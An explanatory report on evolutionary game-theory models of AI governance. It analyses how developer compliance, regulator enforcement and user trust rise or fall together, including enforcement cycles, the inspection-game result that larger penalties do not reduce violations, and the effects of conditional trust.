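# Evolutionary models of trust between AI developers, regulators and users

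## The three parties, their choices and how strategies spread

Evolutionary models of AI governance describe mathematically how safe development, enforcement of safety rules and public trust in AI rise or fall together. The models include three groups: developers, the firms that build AI systems; regulators, which are meant to enforce safety rules on those firms; and users, the people and organisations that decide whether to adopt the systems. Members of each group copy whatever has been working better for their peers, and the modellers work out where the copying leads. Governments want firms to build trustworthy AI and the public to trust it, which is an explicit aim of the European Union's AI Act. It is unclear whether rules can achieve either when developers, regulators and users all act in their own interest.

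In a single encounter, for example, a clinic is deciding whether to adopt an AI system that reads scans. The firm that built it either followed the safety rules, at extra expense, or cut corners, and the clinic cannot see which. A regulator either spends money to check such firms and punish violators, or does not. The clinic benefits if it adopts a safe system, benefits less or is harmed if the system is unsafe, and neither gains nor loses if it adopts nothing.

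Each party has an incentive to act in ways that can hurt the others. The firm earns the same from a sale whether or not it did the safety work, so that work only adds cost unless a regulator catches the omission. The regulator earns the same income from an adopted system whether or not it checked it. A clinic can protect itself by not adopting the system, but then a careful firm has paid for safety work without making a sale, and a diligent regulator has paid for enforcement without earning any income.

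*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) turned this situation into the literature's central model. *Applied Mathematics and Computation* published the journal version online in July 2025, in an issue dated January 2026.

### Where the models came from

The first game models of AI development included only the firms. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each able to finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. They solved for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In their model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams know more about one another.

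*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applied evolutionary game theory to the race. In its model, unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but run a risk p_r of a disaster that wipes out their gains. When the prize is close, unsafe behaviour both spreads and leaves developers worse off as a group only if p_r lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.33 and 0.78 when s is 1.5. Below this range, the extra speed is worth the risk to developers as a group, and above it they behave safely without regulation, so regulation helps only within it. The model represents regulation as a single number, the probability that an unsafe developer is found out. It has no regulators who choose whether to enforce and no customers who might refuse to buy.

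One reason to treat the enforcer as a player with its own interests came from a policy proposal. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI firms to buy oversight from one of them. Firms could switch regulators, and competition would push regulators to invent better and cheaper methods. It would also tempt them to go easy on their customers, a danger that Clark and Hadfield discuss at length, citing the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. As a safeguard, the government would measure results and could revoke licences. They restated the proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), again with government setting the goals and licensed regulators devising the methods.

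Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, then built a model with two populations, private regulators and AI companies, but still no users. A regulator could pay for good detection or detect nothing. They compared two ways for a government to reward regulators, either with a bounty for each violator caught or with a payment that a regulator receives unless it misses something it should have found. The bounty did badly because companies adapt to how hard regulators look. Once companies behave well, there are few violators left to catch, and regulators lose the income that paid for detection.

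*The stuff we swim in*, a 2023 essay by Powers, Linnyk and colleagues, makes the clearest case for bringing in users and for doubting regulators. They attack what they call the triangle, in which regulators write rules, firms comply, and people trust the resulting certified systems because they trust the institutions behind them. They object that this ignores that firms and regulators "can have objectives of their own". Law also lags behind technology, and those with much to gain exploit the gap, as the CumEx tax scandal showed. Powers and colleagues grant that regulation works where conditions change slowly, as with periodic vehicle inspection. Their remedies are public education and a stronger role for journalists and academics. The later mathematical work includes self-interested regulators but omits culture, knowledge and the political power of large firms, which they consider just as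 important.

The mathematical framework comes from separate work on environmental policy. *Paradigm shifts and the interplay between state, business and civil sectors* (Encarnação, Santos and colleagues, 2016) modelled government, companies and citizens as three populations. Members of each population have two options, and each interaction involves one member from each population. Alalawi and colleagues kept that structure and changed the payoffs.

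The Anh Han of Teesside University is an author of every study named so far except the 2013 race model, the regulatory-market proposal and this environmental work. Agreement among his studies is therefore agreement within one research programme. That programme is still growing, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the joint evolution of firms, users and regulators among six research directions.

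### The payoff table

In the model of Alalawi and colleagues, a user either trusts and adopts an AI system (T) or does not (N). A developer (“creator” in their terms) complies with the rules (C) or defects (D). A regulator enforces the rules (C) or does not (D). Each outcome has a three-letter label in the order user, developer, regulator. In TDC, for example, the user adopts an unsafe system and the regulator catches its developer.

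The numbers in the last column below use b_U = b_P = b_R = 4, c_P = c_R = 0.5, u = 1.5 and v = 0.5, which come from the simulations of Alalawi and colleagues. They also use ε = −0.5, which is only an illustration.

| State | User | Developer | Regulator | With numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCC | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R | 4, 3.5, 3.5 |
| TCD | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R | 4, 3.5, 4 |
| TDC | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v | −2, 2.5, 3 |
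| TDD | εb_U | b_P | b_R | −2, 4, 4 |
| NCC | 0 | −c_P | −c_R | 0, −0.5, −0.5 |
| NCD | 0 | −c_P | 0 | 0, −0.5, 0 |
| NDC | 0 | 0 | −c_R | 0, 0, −0.5 |
| NDD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When the user adopts, the user gains b_U, the developer gains b_P and the regulator gains b_R. The developer's extra cost of building safely is c_P, and the regulator's cost of writing rules and being able to detect violations is c_R. Both costs apply even if nobody adopts. A developer caught defecting loses u, and imposing that penalty costs the regulator a further v.

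The risk factor ε is the fraction of the normal benefit that a user gets from an unsafe system. At ε = 1 an unsafe system is as good as a safe one, at 0 it is worthless, and below 0 it does net harm. The name is a little misleading because a higher ε means less risk.

In the table, enforcement never protects the user in the encounter where it happens. In TDC, the regulator catches the developer, but the user still receives εb_U. Regulators protect users only by changing what developers do later. The market also does not reward an individual developer for safety. When a user cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, the developer earns b_P for either, so a careful developer helps sustain public confidence that benefits careless rivals equally.

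A regulator earns b_R only when users adopt. Alalawi and colleagues describe it as funding, and say a regulator might care about it because governments may delegate enforcement to private audit firms that maximise profit. The assumption fits a public agency with a fixed annual budget much less well than an auditor whose fees come from products that sell. This hardly matters in the table, because enforcing and idle regulators collect the same b_R. It matters a great deal under conditional trust (CT), where users adopt only when they know that the regulator enforces. An idle regulator then loses income when users don't adopt, and this loss pushes it to enforce. A regulator with a fixed budget would not have that incentive.

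### Payoff, imitation and three populations

In evolutionary game theory, players try a strategy, receive a payoff, see how others are doing and sometimes copy those who do better. They don't need to fully understand the game, whereas classical game theory usually assumes that players reason their way to the best choice. "Evolution" here means only that the mix of behaviours changes over time, not that players have offspring.

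The three groups must be separate populations because people copy others in their own position. A user who sees a developer making money cannot become a non-compliant developer, but may notice that other users did better by not using the AI. How strategies spread therefore depends only on the payoff gap between the two options open to the same party, so it makes no difference whether developers earn ten times as much as regulators.

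Three numbers describe the system: the share of users who trust (x), the share of developers who comply (y) and the share of regulators who enforce (z). Each lies between 0 and 1, so every possible situation is a point in a cube whose corners are the eight states in the table.

The standard equation for movement through the cube is the replicator equation. A strategy's share grows at a rate equal to the share itself times the difference between the strategy's payoff and the average payoff in its population. With two strategies that reduces, for developers, to

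dy/dt = y(1 − y)(f_C − f_D)

where f_C and f_D are the average payoffs from complying and defecting. Users and regulators have equations of the same form. The factor y(1 − y) reflects how often developers of different kinds come across each other. It is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone does the same thing, since nobody can copy a behaviour that has no practitioners.

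Suppose, for example, that 80% of users trust (x = 0.8), 30% of developers comply (y = 0.3) and 60% of regulators enforce (z = 0.6), with the payoffs above. A complying developer makes a sale with probability 0.8 and always bears the safety cost, for an average payoff of 0.8 × 4 − 0.5 = 2.7. A defecting developer makes the same sales but both sells and gets caught with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, for an average of 3.2 − 0.48 × 1.5 = 2.48. Complying therefore averages 0.22 more, and the share of compliant developers grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.22, or about 0.046. Over a tenth of a unit of time, it rises from 30% to roughly 30.5%. The shares of users and regulators change at the same time, so the payoffs need recalculating before the next step.

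If only 40% of regulators enforced, a defecting developer would average 2.72 and compliance would start to shrink. In general f_C − f_D = uxz − c_P, so compliance spreads only while xz is greater than c_P/u, which is one third with these numbers. If fewer than a third of users adopt, no amount of enforcement makes compliance the better strategy, because the penalty applies only to developers who have a customer. Regulators do worse by enforcing at every point in the cube, so the basic model cannot sustain safe AI without some addition.

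To find out where the system settles, modellers look for points where all three rates are zero and ask what happens after a small disturbance. At a corner, they can add a few dissenters to each population and check whether they earn more than the majority. At the corner NDD, nobody adopts, complies or enforces. With ε = −0.5, a lone adopter gets −2 instead of 0, while a lone complying developer and a lone enforcing regulator each get −0.5 instead of 0. All three lose by dissenting, so NDD is stable. With ε = +0.5, a lone adopter would gain 2 and others would follow, so NDD would not be stable. The three payoff differences between dissenters and the majority are the eigenvalues of the system's Jacobian matrix at the corner, and stability requires all of them to be negative.

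Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives a short proof that copying follows the replicator equation when there are two strategies and a very large population, provided that people copy only peers with higher payoffs and do so with a probability proportional to the payoff gap. He also points out that a popular alternative, the Fermi rule, does not lead to exactly this equation. Alalawi and colleagues use the replicator equation for infinite populations and the Fermi rule for finite ones, so the two halves of their analysis differ in more than population size. The effect on their results looks limited, because they compare average payoffs, and under both rules the strategy with the higher payoff tends to spread and the same corners are stable. But strategies spread at different speeds under the two rules, which could matter where the outcome depends on which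 group moves first.

### Finite populations

In the simulations of Alalawi and colleagues, each group has 100 members. At every step, one randomly chosen individual may copy the strategy of another member of the same group. Under the Fermi rule, a bigger payoff advantage makes copying more likely but never certain. At their selection strength (β = 0.1), an individual copies a peer whose payoff is 4 higher about 60% of the time and one whose payoff is 4 lower about 40% of the time.

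Because copying is this noisy, a worse strategy sometimes takes over a whole group and a better one sometimes dies out, neither of which can happen under the replicator equation. With copying alone, every group would end up uniform and stay that way. The modellers therefore add mutation, an occasional random switch to a strategy that nobody is using. When mutations are rare, the system stays at one corner of the cube until a mutant appears. The mutant strategy then either dies out or, with a probability called the fixation probability, takes over its group and moves the system to a neighbouring corner.

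The replicator equation shows where the system ends up from a particular starting point, while the finite model gives the stationary distribution, the share of time the system spends at each corner over the long run, wherever it began. In the finite model, a series of chance events can move the population away from a corner even if that corner is stable in the replicator equation.

The model may not fit regulators well. It assumes that a hundred regulators watch and imitate one another, but most countries have only a handful. Bova and colleagues note that there may be far fewer regulators than AI companies, but they set both populations at 50.

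### Two meanings of trust

Alalawi and colleagues define trusting an AI system as adopting it. Trust could mean little else in a single encounter. A user who plays T adopts the system and is taken to trust the developer and the regulator together, while a user who plays N does not adopt it.

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, object to this habit, which is common well beyond AI. They argue that trust is one cause of adoption, so a model that uses one symbol for both cannot show what trust contributes. They instead define trusting someone as checking on them less. A player begins by checking its partner every round, which lowers its payoff. Once the partner's record is good enough, the player checks only occasionally, but it returns to checking every round if it catches a betrayal. Trusting saves the player effort but makes it easier to exploit. An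 observer can measure this kind of trust by seeing whether the checks take place, without knowing what the player thinks.

Han, Perret and Powers had already applied the idea to AI in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020). They found that strategies of this kind do best when an interaction is repeated many times and is of intermediate importance. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) have since applied the idea to users and developers who interact repeatedly, but they model the regulator as a fixed penalty for unsafe developers rather than as a player. They write the cost of one check as ε, but this report uses m because ε stands for the risk factor in the three-party model.

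A lawyer who uses a chatbot every day but verifies every citation has adopted it without trusting it, in Perret and colleagues' sense, yet counts as trusting it in the three-party model. Conditional trust (CT) is an even odder use of the word, because a CT user consults the regulator's reputation before adopting, which is effectively a check. This check takes no effort because the model makes reputations public.

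This difference in vocabulary often explains why policy advice seems to conflict. Alalawi and colleagues look for conditions under which trust becomes universal, while Bashir and colleagues warn that users must not trust fully. A world in which nearly everyone uses safe AI and occasionally checks it would satisfy both.

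## Equilibrium analysis: why regulators stop enforcing

In the basic three-party model, safe development and enforcement never last, because a regulator always earns more by not enforcing. This follows from comparing the two options open to each party in the payoff table. Alalawi and colleagues find that

- users gain b_U(y + ε(1 − y)) by adopting
- developers gain −c_P + uxz by complying
- regulators gain −c_R − x(1 − y)v by enforcing

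A user who adopts an AI system gets b_U if it is safe, which has probability y, and εb_U if it is unsafe. A developer that complies pays c_P but avoids the penalty u, which it would otherwise face with probability xz.

Enforcing lowers a regulator's payoff by c_R in every encounter. It lowers the payoff by a further v when the regulator punishes a developer whose unsafe system the user has adopted, which happens with probability x(1 − y). The income b_R cancels, so the expression contains only costs. With the payoffs used so far, enforcing leaves a regulator 0.5 worse off when every developer complies, and 1.0 worse off when every user adopts and every developer defects, which is when enforcement would do the most good.

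### Why a harsher penalty does not help

Enforcement declines from any starting point where some regulators are idle. The ratio of enforcing to idle regulators falls at a rate of at least c_R. If c_R is 0.5 and 99% of regulators enforce at the start, fewer than half will be enforcing within 9.2 units of time.

The penalty u appears only in the developers' expression, so it cannot slow this decline, but it does change how long developers keep complying. If every user adopts and half of the regulators enforce, then with u = 1.5, compliance spreads until enforcement drops below a third, which takes at most 1.4 units of time. With u = 50, compliance spreads until enforcement drops below 1%, which takes at most 9.2 units. Developers therefore still stop complying when the penalty is 33 times as large, but they do so a few units of time later.

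Once regulators have stopped enforcing and developers have stopped complying, users face only unsafe systems and gain εb_U by adopting. If ε is positive, all users adopt and the model ends at TDD; if ε is negative, none adopt and it ends at NDD. Every path that starts with all strategies present in each group leads to one of these two states.

The two failures harm different parties. With ε = 0.5, users get 2 at TDD instead of the 4 they would get at TCC, but developers and regulators each get 4 instead of 3.5, so only users would want to return to TCC. At NDD all three parties get nothing, so all of them would prefer TCC, but none can bring it about by changing only its own behaviour.

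If regulators could not quit (z fixed at 1) and ε were above zero, users would adopt, developers would lose more from the penalty than from the safety work, and the system would settle at TCC. With ε below zero, even perfect enforcement may not be enough. For ε = −0.5 and u = 1.5, adoption and compliance both rise to 100% if each starts above one third, and both fall to zero if each starts below it. This is because developers with few customers lose little from the penalty, and users will not adopt while most developers defect. Harmful AI therefore adds a second problem to the regulators' lack of motive, which is that adoption and compliance must start high enough to rise.

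### Paying regulators for each catch

An obvious remedy is to pay regulators for doing their job. Alalawi and colleagues add a detection reward, b_fo, which a regulator receives when it catches an unsafe developer whose system a user has adopted. A regulator's gain from enforcing becomes

−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v)

The net reward, b_fo − v, is the regulator's reward minus the cost of imposing the penalty. If it does not exceed c_R, the regulator never gains by enforcing and the old end states return. In the paper's numerical runs, the net reward is 1.5, with c_P = c_R = 0.5 and u = 1.5, so the regulator gains by enforcing whenever users adopt unsafe systems in more than a third of encounters.

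At TCC, however, every developer complies, so y = 1 and the reward term is zero. No matter how large the reward for each catch, a regulator that stopped checking would still save 0.5, because there is nobody to catch. The reward can restore enforcement after it has collapsed, but it cannot sustain enforcement once every developer complies.

The table below shows what one member of each group would gain by switching strategy alone at each corner of the cube, with b_U = 4. A corner is stable only if all three of its entries are negative.

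| State | User | Developer | Regulator | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCC | −4 | −1 | +0.5 | No |
| TCD | −4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | No |
| TDC | −4ε | +1 | −1 | No |
| TDD | −4ε | −0.5 | +1 | No |
| NCC | +4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | No |
| NCD | +4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | No |
| NDC | +4ε | −0.5 | +0.5 | No |
| NDD | +4ε | −0.5 | −0.5 | Only if ε < 0 |

The 2024 preprint by Alalawi and colleagues differs from this table on one point. It mistakenly lists TCD as stable when ε is below zero and c_P is less than u. No regulator enforces at TCD, so a developer that drops its safety work saves c_P and risks nothing. The preprint's own formula for the eigenvalue for this change gives c_P, which is positive, so TCD is unstable. The preprint correctly lists TCD as unstable when ε is above zero, but the sign of ε doesn't affect any payoff comparison at a corner where every system is safe. The error matters because if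 TCD were stable, safe development could continue after the enforcement that produced it stopped.

The penalty, u, still has to exceed the cost of complying, c_P. If u is smaller than c_P, developers do better to defect and accept the penalty, while regulators earn a reward each time they catch them. If ε is also above zero, TDC is stable, and everyone uses unsafe AI even though regulators are diligent.

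### The enforcement cycle

When ε is above zero, users always gain by adopting, so x rises towards 1 and only developers and regulators keep changing. Setting x = 1 and putting in the numbers gives

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1.5z − 0.5)

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(1 − 1.5y)

Compliance grows while more than a third of regulators enforce, and enforcement grows while fewer than two thirds of developers comply. If half the developers comply and half the regulators enforce at the start, both shares rise. Once compliance passes two thirds, regulators catch too few defectors to justify looking for them, and some stop enforcing. When enforcement falls below a third, developers begin to defect. Once compliance drops below two thirds, enforcement becomes worthwhile again, so regulators resume it and compliance eventually recovers. From this starting point, compliance swings between about 43% and 86%, and enforcement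 between about 14% and 57%.

Average enforcement follows from dividing the developers' equation by y(1 − y), which gives d/dt ln(y/(1 − y)) = uz − c_P. Over a complete cycle, y returns to its starting value, so the left side averages zero and uz averages c_P. Average enforcement is therefore c_P/u, or one third. The same calculation with the regulators' equation shows that the share of defecting developers averages c_R/(b_fo − v), also one third, so average compliance is two thirds.

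In their journal abstract, Alalawi and colleagues predict "some level of safe development and user trust" when the technology is not too risky. With these numbers, every user adopts even though one in three systems is unsafe.

The preprint describes the oscillation as a "stable limit cycle", meaning a loop that draws in nearby paths. With x fixed at 1 it is something weaker. The quantity

y²(1 − y) × z(1 − z)²

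never changes along a path, as differentiating it with the two equations confirms. It equals 1/64 when the system starts with half of each group cooperating, and it stays at 1/64. Each starting point therefore has its own closed loop, and the system neither approaches a common cycle nor settles at the centre, where y = 2/3 and z = 1/3. If 90% of each group cooperates at the start, compliance swings between about 7% and 99.5%, and enforcement between about 0.5% and 93%. The averages are the same as on the smaller loop, but this is a much worse world to live in, with long periods when nearly every system on sale is unsafe.

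On such wide loops, the system also stays near the corners for a long time. When 99.5% of developers comply and almost no regulators enforce, defectors take more than ten units of time to grow to half of the population. Someone who observes only this period, or stops a simulation too soon, could easily mistake the high compliance for a lasting success.

Closed loops are also fragile because they depend on copying that follows the replicator equation exactly. If a small fraction of developers and regulators switch strategies at random as well as copying, paths spiral in towards a steady mixture close to the centre. The averages are therefore more reliable than the oscillation, and the model is weak evidence that enforcement will come in regular waves.

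For harmful AI, the outcome depends on where the populations start. In several runs by Alalawi and colleagues, trust never develops, regulators have nothing to gain, and the system ends at NDD. The cycle can also survive if nearly everyone adopts at the start. Over a full loop, an adopter gains b_U(2/3 + ε/3) on average, which is positive when ε is above −2. Because two thirds of systems are safe on average, users who already trust AI may keep using it even if an unsafe system does somewhat more harm than a safe one does good. The model also has a point inside the cube where all three groups could remain mixed, but it is always unstable.

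### What the inspection game says about penalties

Doubling the penalty to u = 3 halves average enforcement to one sixth but leaves average compliance at two thirds. Developers comply more at first. Regulators then find fewer violators and enforce less often, until defecting is as attractive as before.

Political scientists have known this result for decades. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, analysed a driver deciding whether to speed and a police force deciding whether to patrol. The driver prefers to speed only if the police are not patrolling, and the police prefer to patrol only if the driver is speeding. Whatever fixed choices they make, one side wants to switch, so in the only equilibrium both sides randomise. The probability of speeding must make the police indifferent between patrolling and not patrolling, so it depends on their payoffs and not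 on the fine. A larger fine reduces patrolling in equilibrium but leaves the rate of speeding unchanged.

With x = 1, the AI model is the same game as Tsebelis's. Putting its payoffs into his formulas gives a violation rate of c_R/(b_fo − v) and an enforcement rate of c_P/u, which equal the averages over the cycle. The comparison also shows what is wrong with the basic model. Tsebelis assumes that police would rather enforce the law than ignore a violation, but AI regulators would rather ignore it unless they are rewarded for detecting it.

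He also argued that people who adopt whichever strategy has the higher payoff would reach the same equilibrium as rational players. Under the replicator equation, the populations circle the equilibrium without reaching it, and only their averages over time match it.

Tsebelis called the usual reasoning about fines the Robinson Crusoe fallacy because it ignores how the opponent reacts. He extended the argument to regulated industries and to rewards for good behaviour. In the AI model, a subsidy that halves the cost of safety work also halves average enforcement and leaves compliance unchanged. Only a subsidy that covers the full cost would make developers comply without a regulator. Tsebelis concluded that the way to reduce violations is to change the monitoring agency's payoffs. In the AI model, raising the net detection reward from 1.5 to 5, or cutting the cost of enforcement from 0.5 to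 0.15, would bring average compliance to about 90%.

Tsebelis restated the argument in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), and others challenged it. In *Crime and Punishment* (1991), Weissing and Ostrom found that it holds in some situations and fails in others, depending on how the players are linked. Tsebelis replied in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) that it still holds when each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and when there are more than two options.

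The empirical support he offered in 1989 was indirect. Researchers had established that frequent enforcement reduces crime, but not that large penalties do. This is only modest evidence for the theory, because weak data could produce the same pattern. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls the mechanism a "strategic incentive effect", in which each side's incentives change only what the other side does.

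Whether the inspection-game result applies to AI depends largely on whether enforcement responds to compliance. It applies to regulators that inspect less when they find few violations, as an auditor whose income depends on detection rewards would. If a law instead requires an agency to inspect a fixed 20% of developers and everyone adopts, developers comply whenever u is above 2.5, and a larger penalty deters violations as usual. The result also assumes that regulators do not keep the fines. If they do, a larger fine also increases the detection reward, which raises compliance.

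The number of regulators also matters. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, studied an inspector who commits to a level of enforcement first, knowing that others will react to it. Stronger incentives to enforce then lead to more violations. The payoffs of the AI model show how this could happen if one large regulator sets the enforcement rate for the whole market. If it enforces in one third of encounters, all developers can comply, and it averages 3.83 with b_R = 4. If it enforces slightly less often, they all defect, and it averages about 4.33 because it collects a reward for every catch. The regulator therefore does best by enforcing just rarely enough that developers keep violating, and a bigger reward strengthens this incentive. With many small regulators, as in the three-party model, the incentive disappears because none can influence developers on its own. The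 problem is therefore most relevant to markets with only a few AI regulators.

### Rewarding regulators for vigilance

Bova and colleagues looked for a payment that would keep working after it had succeeded. In their model, good auditing costs the auditor 1 unit more than poor auditing. A good auditor detects 60% of unsafe companies, while a poor one detects none. Companies see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave. Some are always safe, some always unsafe, and some safe only under a good auditor.

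They set both of their payments at 1.2: the bounty for each catch, which works like the detection reward, and the vigilant payment, which an auditor loses if it misses an unsafe company. Their payoff formulas give an auditor the following profits:

| Companies are | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant payment, good auditor | Vigilant payment, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
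| always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The vigilant payment makes good auditing worthwhile only in the bottom row, and only if it exceeds the extra cost of 1. The bounty fails in every row. With a bounty of 1.2, good auditors lose money even when every company is unsafe. A bounty above 1.67 would fix that, but no bounty can make good auditing worthwhile in the bottom row. Bova and colleagues report that spending more on bounties does not reduce risk, and that mixing them with vigilant payments weakens the vigilant scheme.

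Moving the vigilant payment into the three-party model would not stop the enforcement cycle. An enforcing regulator would always keep the payment, and an idle one would lose it with probability x(1 − y). The difference between their payoffs is the same as with a detection reward of equal size, and imitation depends only on that difference. The advantage in the model of Bova and colleagues comes entirely from companies observing and reacting to their own auditor. If the auditor becomes lax, its companies immediately become unsafe and it loses its payment. Such a reaction is plausible when a company hires its auditor and knows how thorough it is, but less so when the company might be visited by any one of many public inspectors.

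Even then, auditors can become complacent again. If companies become safe whatever their auditor does, a poor auditor earns 1.2 and a good one 0.2 (top row). Auditors then have a reason to do poor audits, and unsafe companies can return. This is the same instability as in TCC, and it partly explains why some auditors in the simulations remain poor.

The scheme also works only if the government can discover what auditors missed. Bova and colleagues say in their preprint that this requires independent monitoring of AI companies and knowledge of the most advanced systems. They regard public monitoring and private regulation as complements, but the requirement is hard to meet, because a main reason to hire private regulators is that governments lack this expertise. Bounties need less such monitoring, but they give regulators a reason to invent or exaggerate violations, especially when companies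 are behaving well.

Bova and colleagues also found that cutting the number of auditors from 50 to 10 made no difference to their results, but cutting the number of AI companies to 10 weakened the benefit of paying auditors.

Bova and colleagues compared the scheme with a government that regulates companies directly, always monitors them closely and achieves the same 60% detection rate. This regulator does better where society wants companies to be safer, because it never becomes complacent. It does worse where the risk is low and speed is valuable, because it keeps punishing companies for risks that are worth taking. Auditors on vigilant payments mostly give up in those conditions, since they cannot deter the companies and lose their payment when they miss an unsafe one. Bova and colleagues therefore favour the market when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. Readers who expect AI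 to do serious harm to outsiders have less reason to agree, because in Bova and colleagues' analysis large harms of that kind make excessive regulation a minor concern.

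## Equilibrium analysis: users who trust only regulators that enforce

Rewarding regulators for detecting violations stops working once every developer complies. Conditional trust (CT), in which users adopt AI only under a regulator known to enforce, can give regulators an incentive that works regardless of how well developers behave. Alalawi and colleagues call these users discerning or critical.

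### The payoffs and the equations

In this version, users choose between conditional trust and refusing AI altogether. Regulators' reputations are public before each encounter and always accurate. The state labels stay the same, except that T is now a discerning user and x is the share of discerning users. The last column uses the same numbers as before, with ε = −0.5 and no detection reward.

| State | User | Developer | Regulator | With numbers |
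|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCC | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R | 4, 3.5, 3.5 |
| TCD | 0 | −c_P | 0 | 0, −0.5, 0 |
| TDC | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v + b_fo | −2, 2.5, 3 |
| TDD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The four states in which the user refuses have the same payoffs as in the basic model.

When the regulator is idle, a discerning user does not adopt, so nobody earns anything and a careful developer has wasted its safety work. Discerning users judge regulators well but know nothing about the product, so relying only on the regulator's reputation can hurt them too. In TCD, the user turns down a safe system worth 4. In TDC, the user adopts an unsafe system and loses 2.

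An idle regulator now earns zero in every state. An enforcing regulator always pays c_R. It earns b_R when it meets a discerning user, which has probability x, and gains a further b_fo − v when the developer is also unsafe, which has probability x(1 − y). A regulator's gain from enforcing is therefore

−c_R + b_R x + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y)

In the basic model, b_R cancelled because idle regulators earned it too. Suppose that 80% of users are discerning, 30% of developers comply and there is no detection reward. Enforcing then leaves a regulator −0.5 + 3.2 − 0.28 = 2.42 better off. In the basic model, enforcing would leave the regulator 0.78 worse off with the same shares.

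The developers' expression, −c_P + uxz, does not change. Developers now sell only when the regulator enforces, but this reduces the sales of safe and unsafe developers equally. Conditional trust therefore gives developers no direct reason to comply, so that incentive must still come from the penalty. Users gain b_U z(y + ε(1 − y)) by choosing conditional trust over refusal. This is the old expression multiplied by z, because users with conditional trust get the same payoff as those who refuse when the regulator does not enforce.

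### When full compliance lasts

The next table shows what one member of each group would gain by switching strategy while everyone else keeps theirs, for a low and a high cost of enforcement.

| State | User | Developer | Regulator, c_R = 0.5 | Regulator, c_R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCC | −4 | −1 | −3.5 | +1 |
| TCD | 0 | +0.5 | +3.5 | −1 |
| TDC | −4ε | +1 | −3 − b_fo | 1.5 − b_fo |
| TDD | 0 | −0.5 | 3 + b_fo | b_fo − 1.5 |
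| NDD | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −5 |

At the three corners missing from the table, somebody always gains by switching.

With c_R = 0.5, anyone who switches strategy at TCC loses, so the state is stable. In general, a developer that drops its safety work gains c_P − u, and a regulator that stops enforcing gains c_R − b_R. TCC is therefore stable exactly when u exceeds c_P and b_R exceeds c_R. Neither the detection reward nor ε matters when every developer complies, so in principle developers can comply, regulators can enforce and users can trust them even where unsafe AI would be very harmful.

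Alalawi and colleagues omit the stability analysis for this model, saying that it is similar to the one for the detection reward. The method is the same, but the result at TCC is the opposite, since a detection reward alone never makes that state stable. In the abstract of the journal version, they say that conditional trust works "provided that the cost of implementing regulations is not too high". More precisely, enforcing must cost a regulator less than it earns when a user adopts (b_R > c_R).

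Suppose that half of each group cooperates at the start, with ε = −0.5 and no detection reward. At first, only 25% of encounters involve both a discerning user and an enforcing regulator, which is less than the one third needed to make compliance worthwhile, so compliance dips. But regulators gain 1.375 by enforcing, and more of them soon enforce. Compliance never falls below 48%, and cooperation in all three groups then climbs towards 100%. In the basic model, the same starting point leads to NDD.

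### When enforcement costs too much

Alalawi and colleagues also try c_R = 5, to represent technology so sophisticated that catching unsafe developers is expensive. They argue this is plausible for advanced AI, because evaluators compete with developers for computing hardware and scarce experts. At TCC, an enforcing regulator now earns 4 but spends 5, so it does better to stop enforcing, even though every user would then refuse to adopt.

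With v = 0.5, regulators never gain by enforcing if the detection reward b_fo is below 1.5, whatever users and developers do. Enforcement then disappears, and adoption disappears with it. When b_fo is above 1.5, regulators gain by enforcing if enough users are discerning and enough developers are unsafe, and the enforcement cycle returns.

With every user discerning, the regulators' equation in this case is

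dz/dt = z(1 − z)(−1 + (b_fo − 0.5)(1 − y))

This equation has the same form as the one for the enforcement cycle without discerning users, except that the regulator's cost is now c_R − b_R = 1 instead of c_R = 5. The averages are derived in the same way: if b_fo is 2.5, half of developers comply and a third of regulators enforce on average.

The loop does not draw in nearby paths here either. Song, Duong and Han (2026), in *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, prove a general result that covers this case. When two groups with two strategies each earn payoffs only from encounters with the other group, a mixed equilibrium is never stable, because it is either a saddle, which repels most nearby paths, or a centre, which is surrounded by closed loops.

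Users may well be worse off for trusting conditionally in this situation. With ε = 0.5 and b_fo = 2.5, they adopt in only a third of encounters and receive an average payoff of 1 over the cycle. If they all adopted unconditionally, regulators would never enforce and every system would be unsafe, but users would receive 2 each time. Alalawi and colleagues likewise find that conditional trust can reduce adoption when regulation is expensive, because users miss out on systems that are imperfect but still useful.

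### The low-trust trap

Even when TCC is stable, the populations may never reach it. If no regulator enforces and no developer complies, neither discerning users nor refusers adopt anything, so they earn the same and neither group grows. The populations can stay in this state with any share of discerning users, from none to all.

A lone regulator that began to enforce would pay c_R in every encounter. When it met a discerning user, it would earn b_R, pay v to punish the developer and collect b_fo. It therefore loses by enforcing, and regulators stay idle, as long as

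x < c_R / (b_R + b_fo − v)

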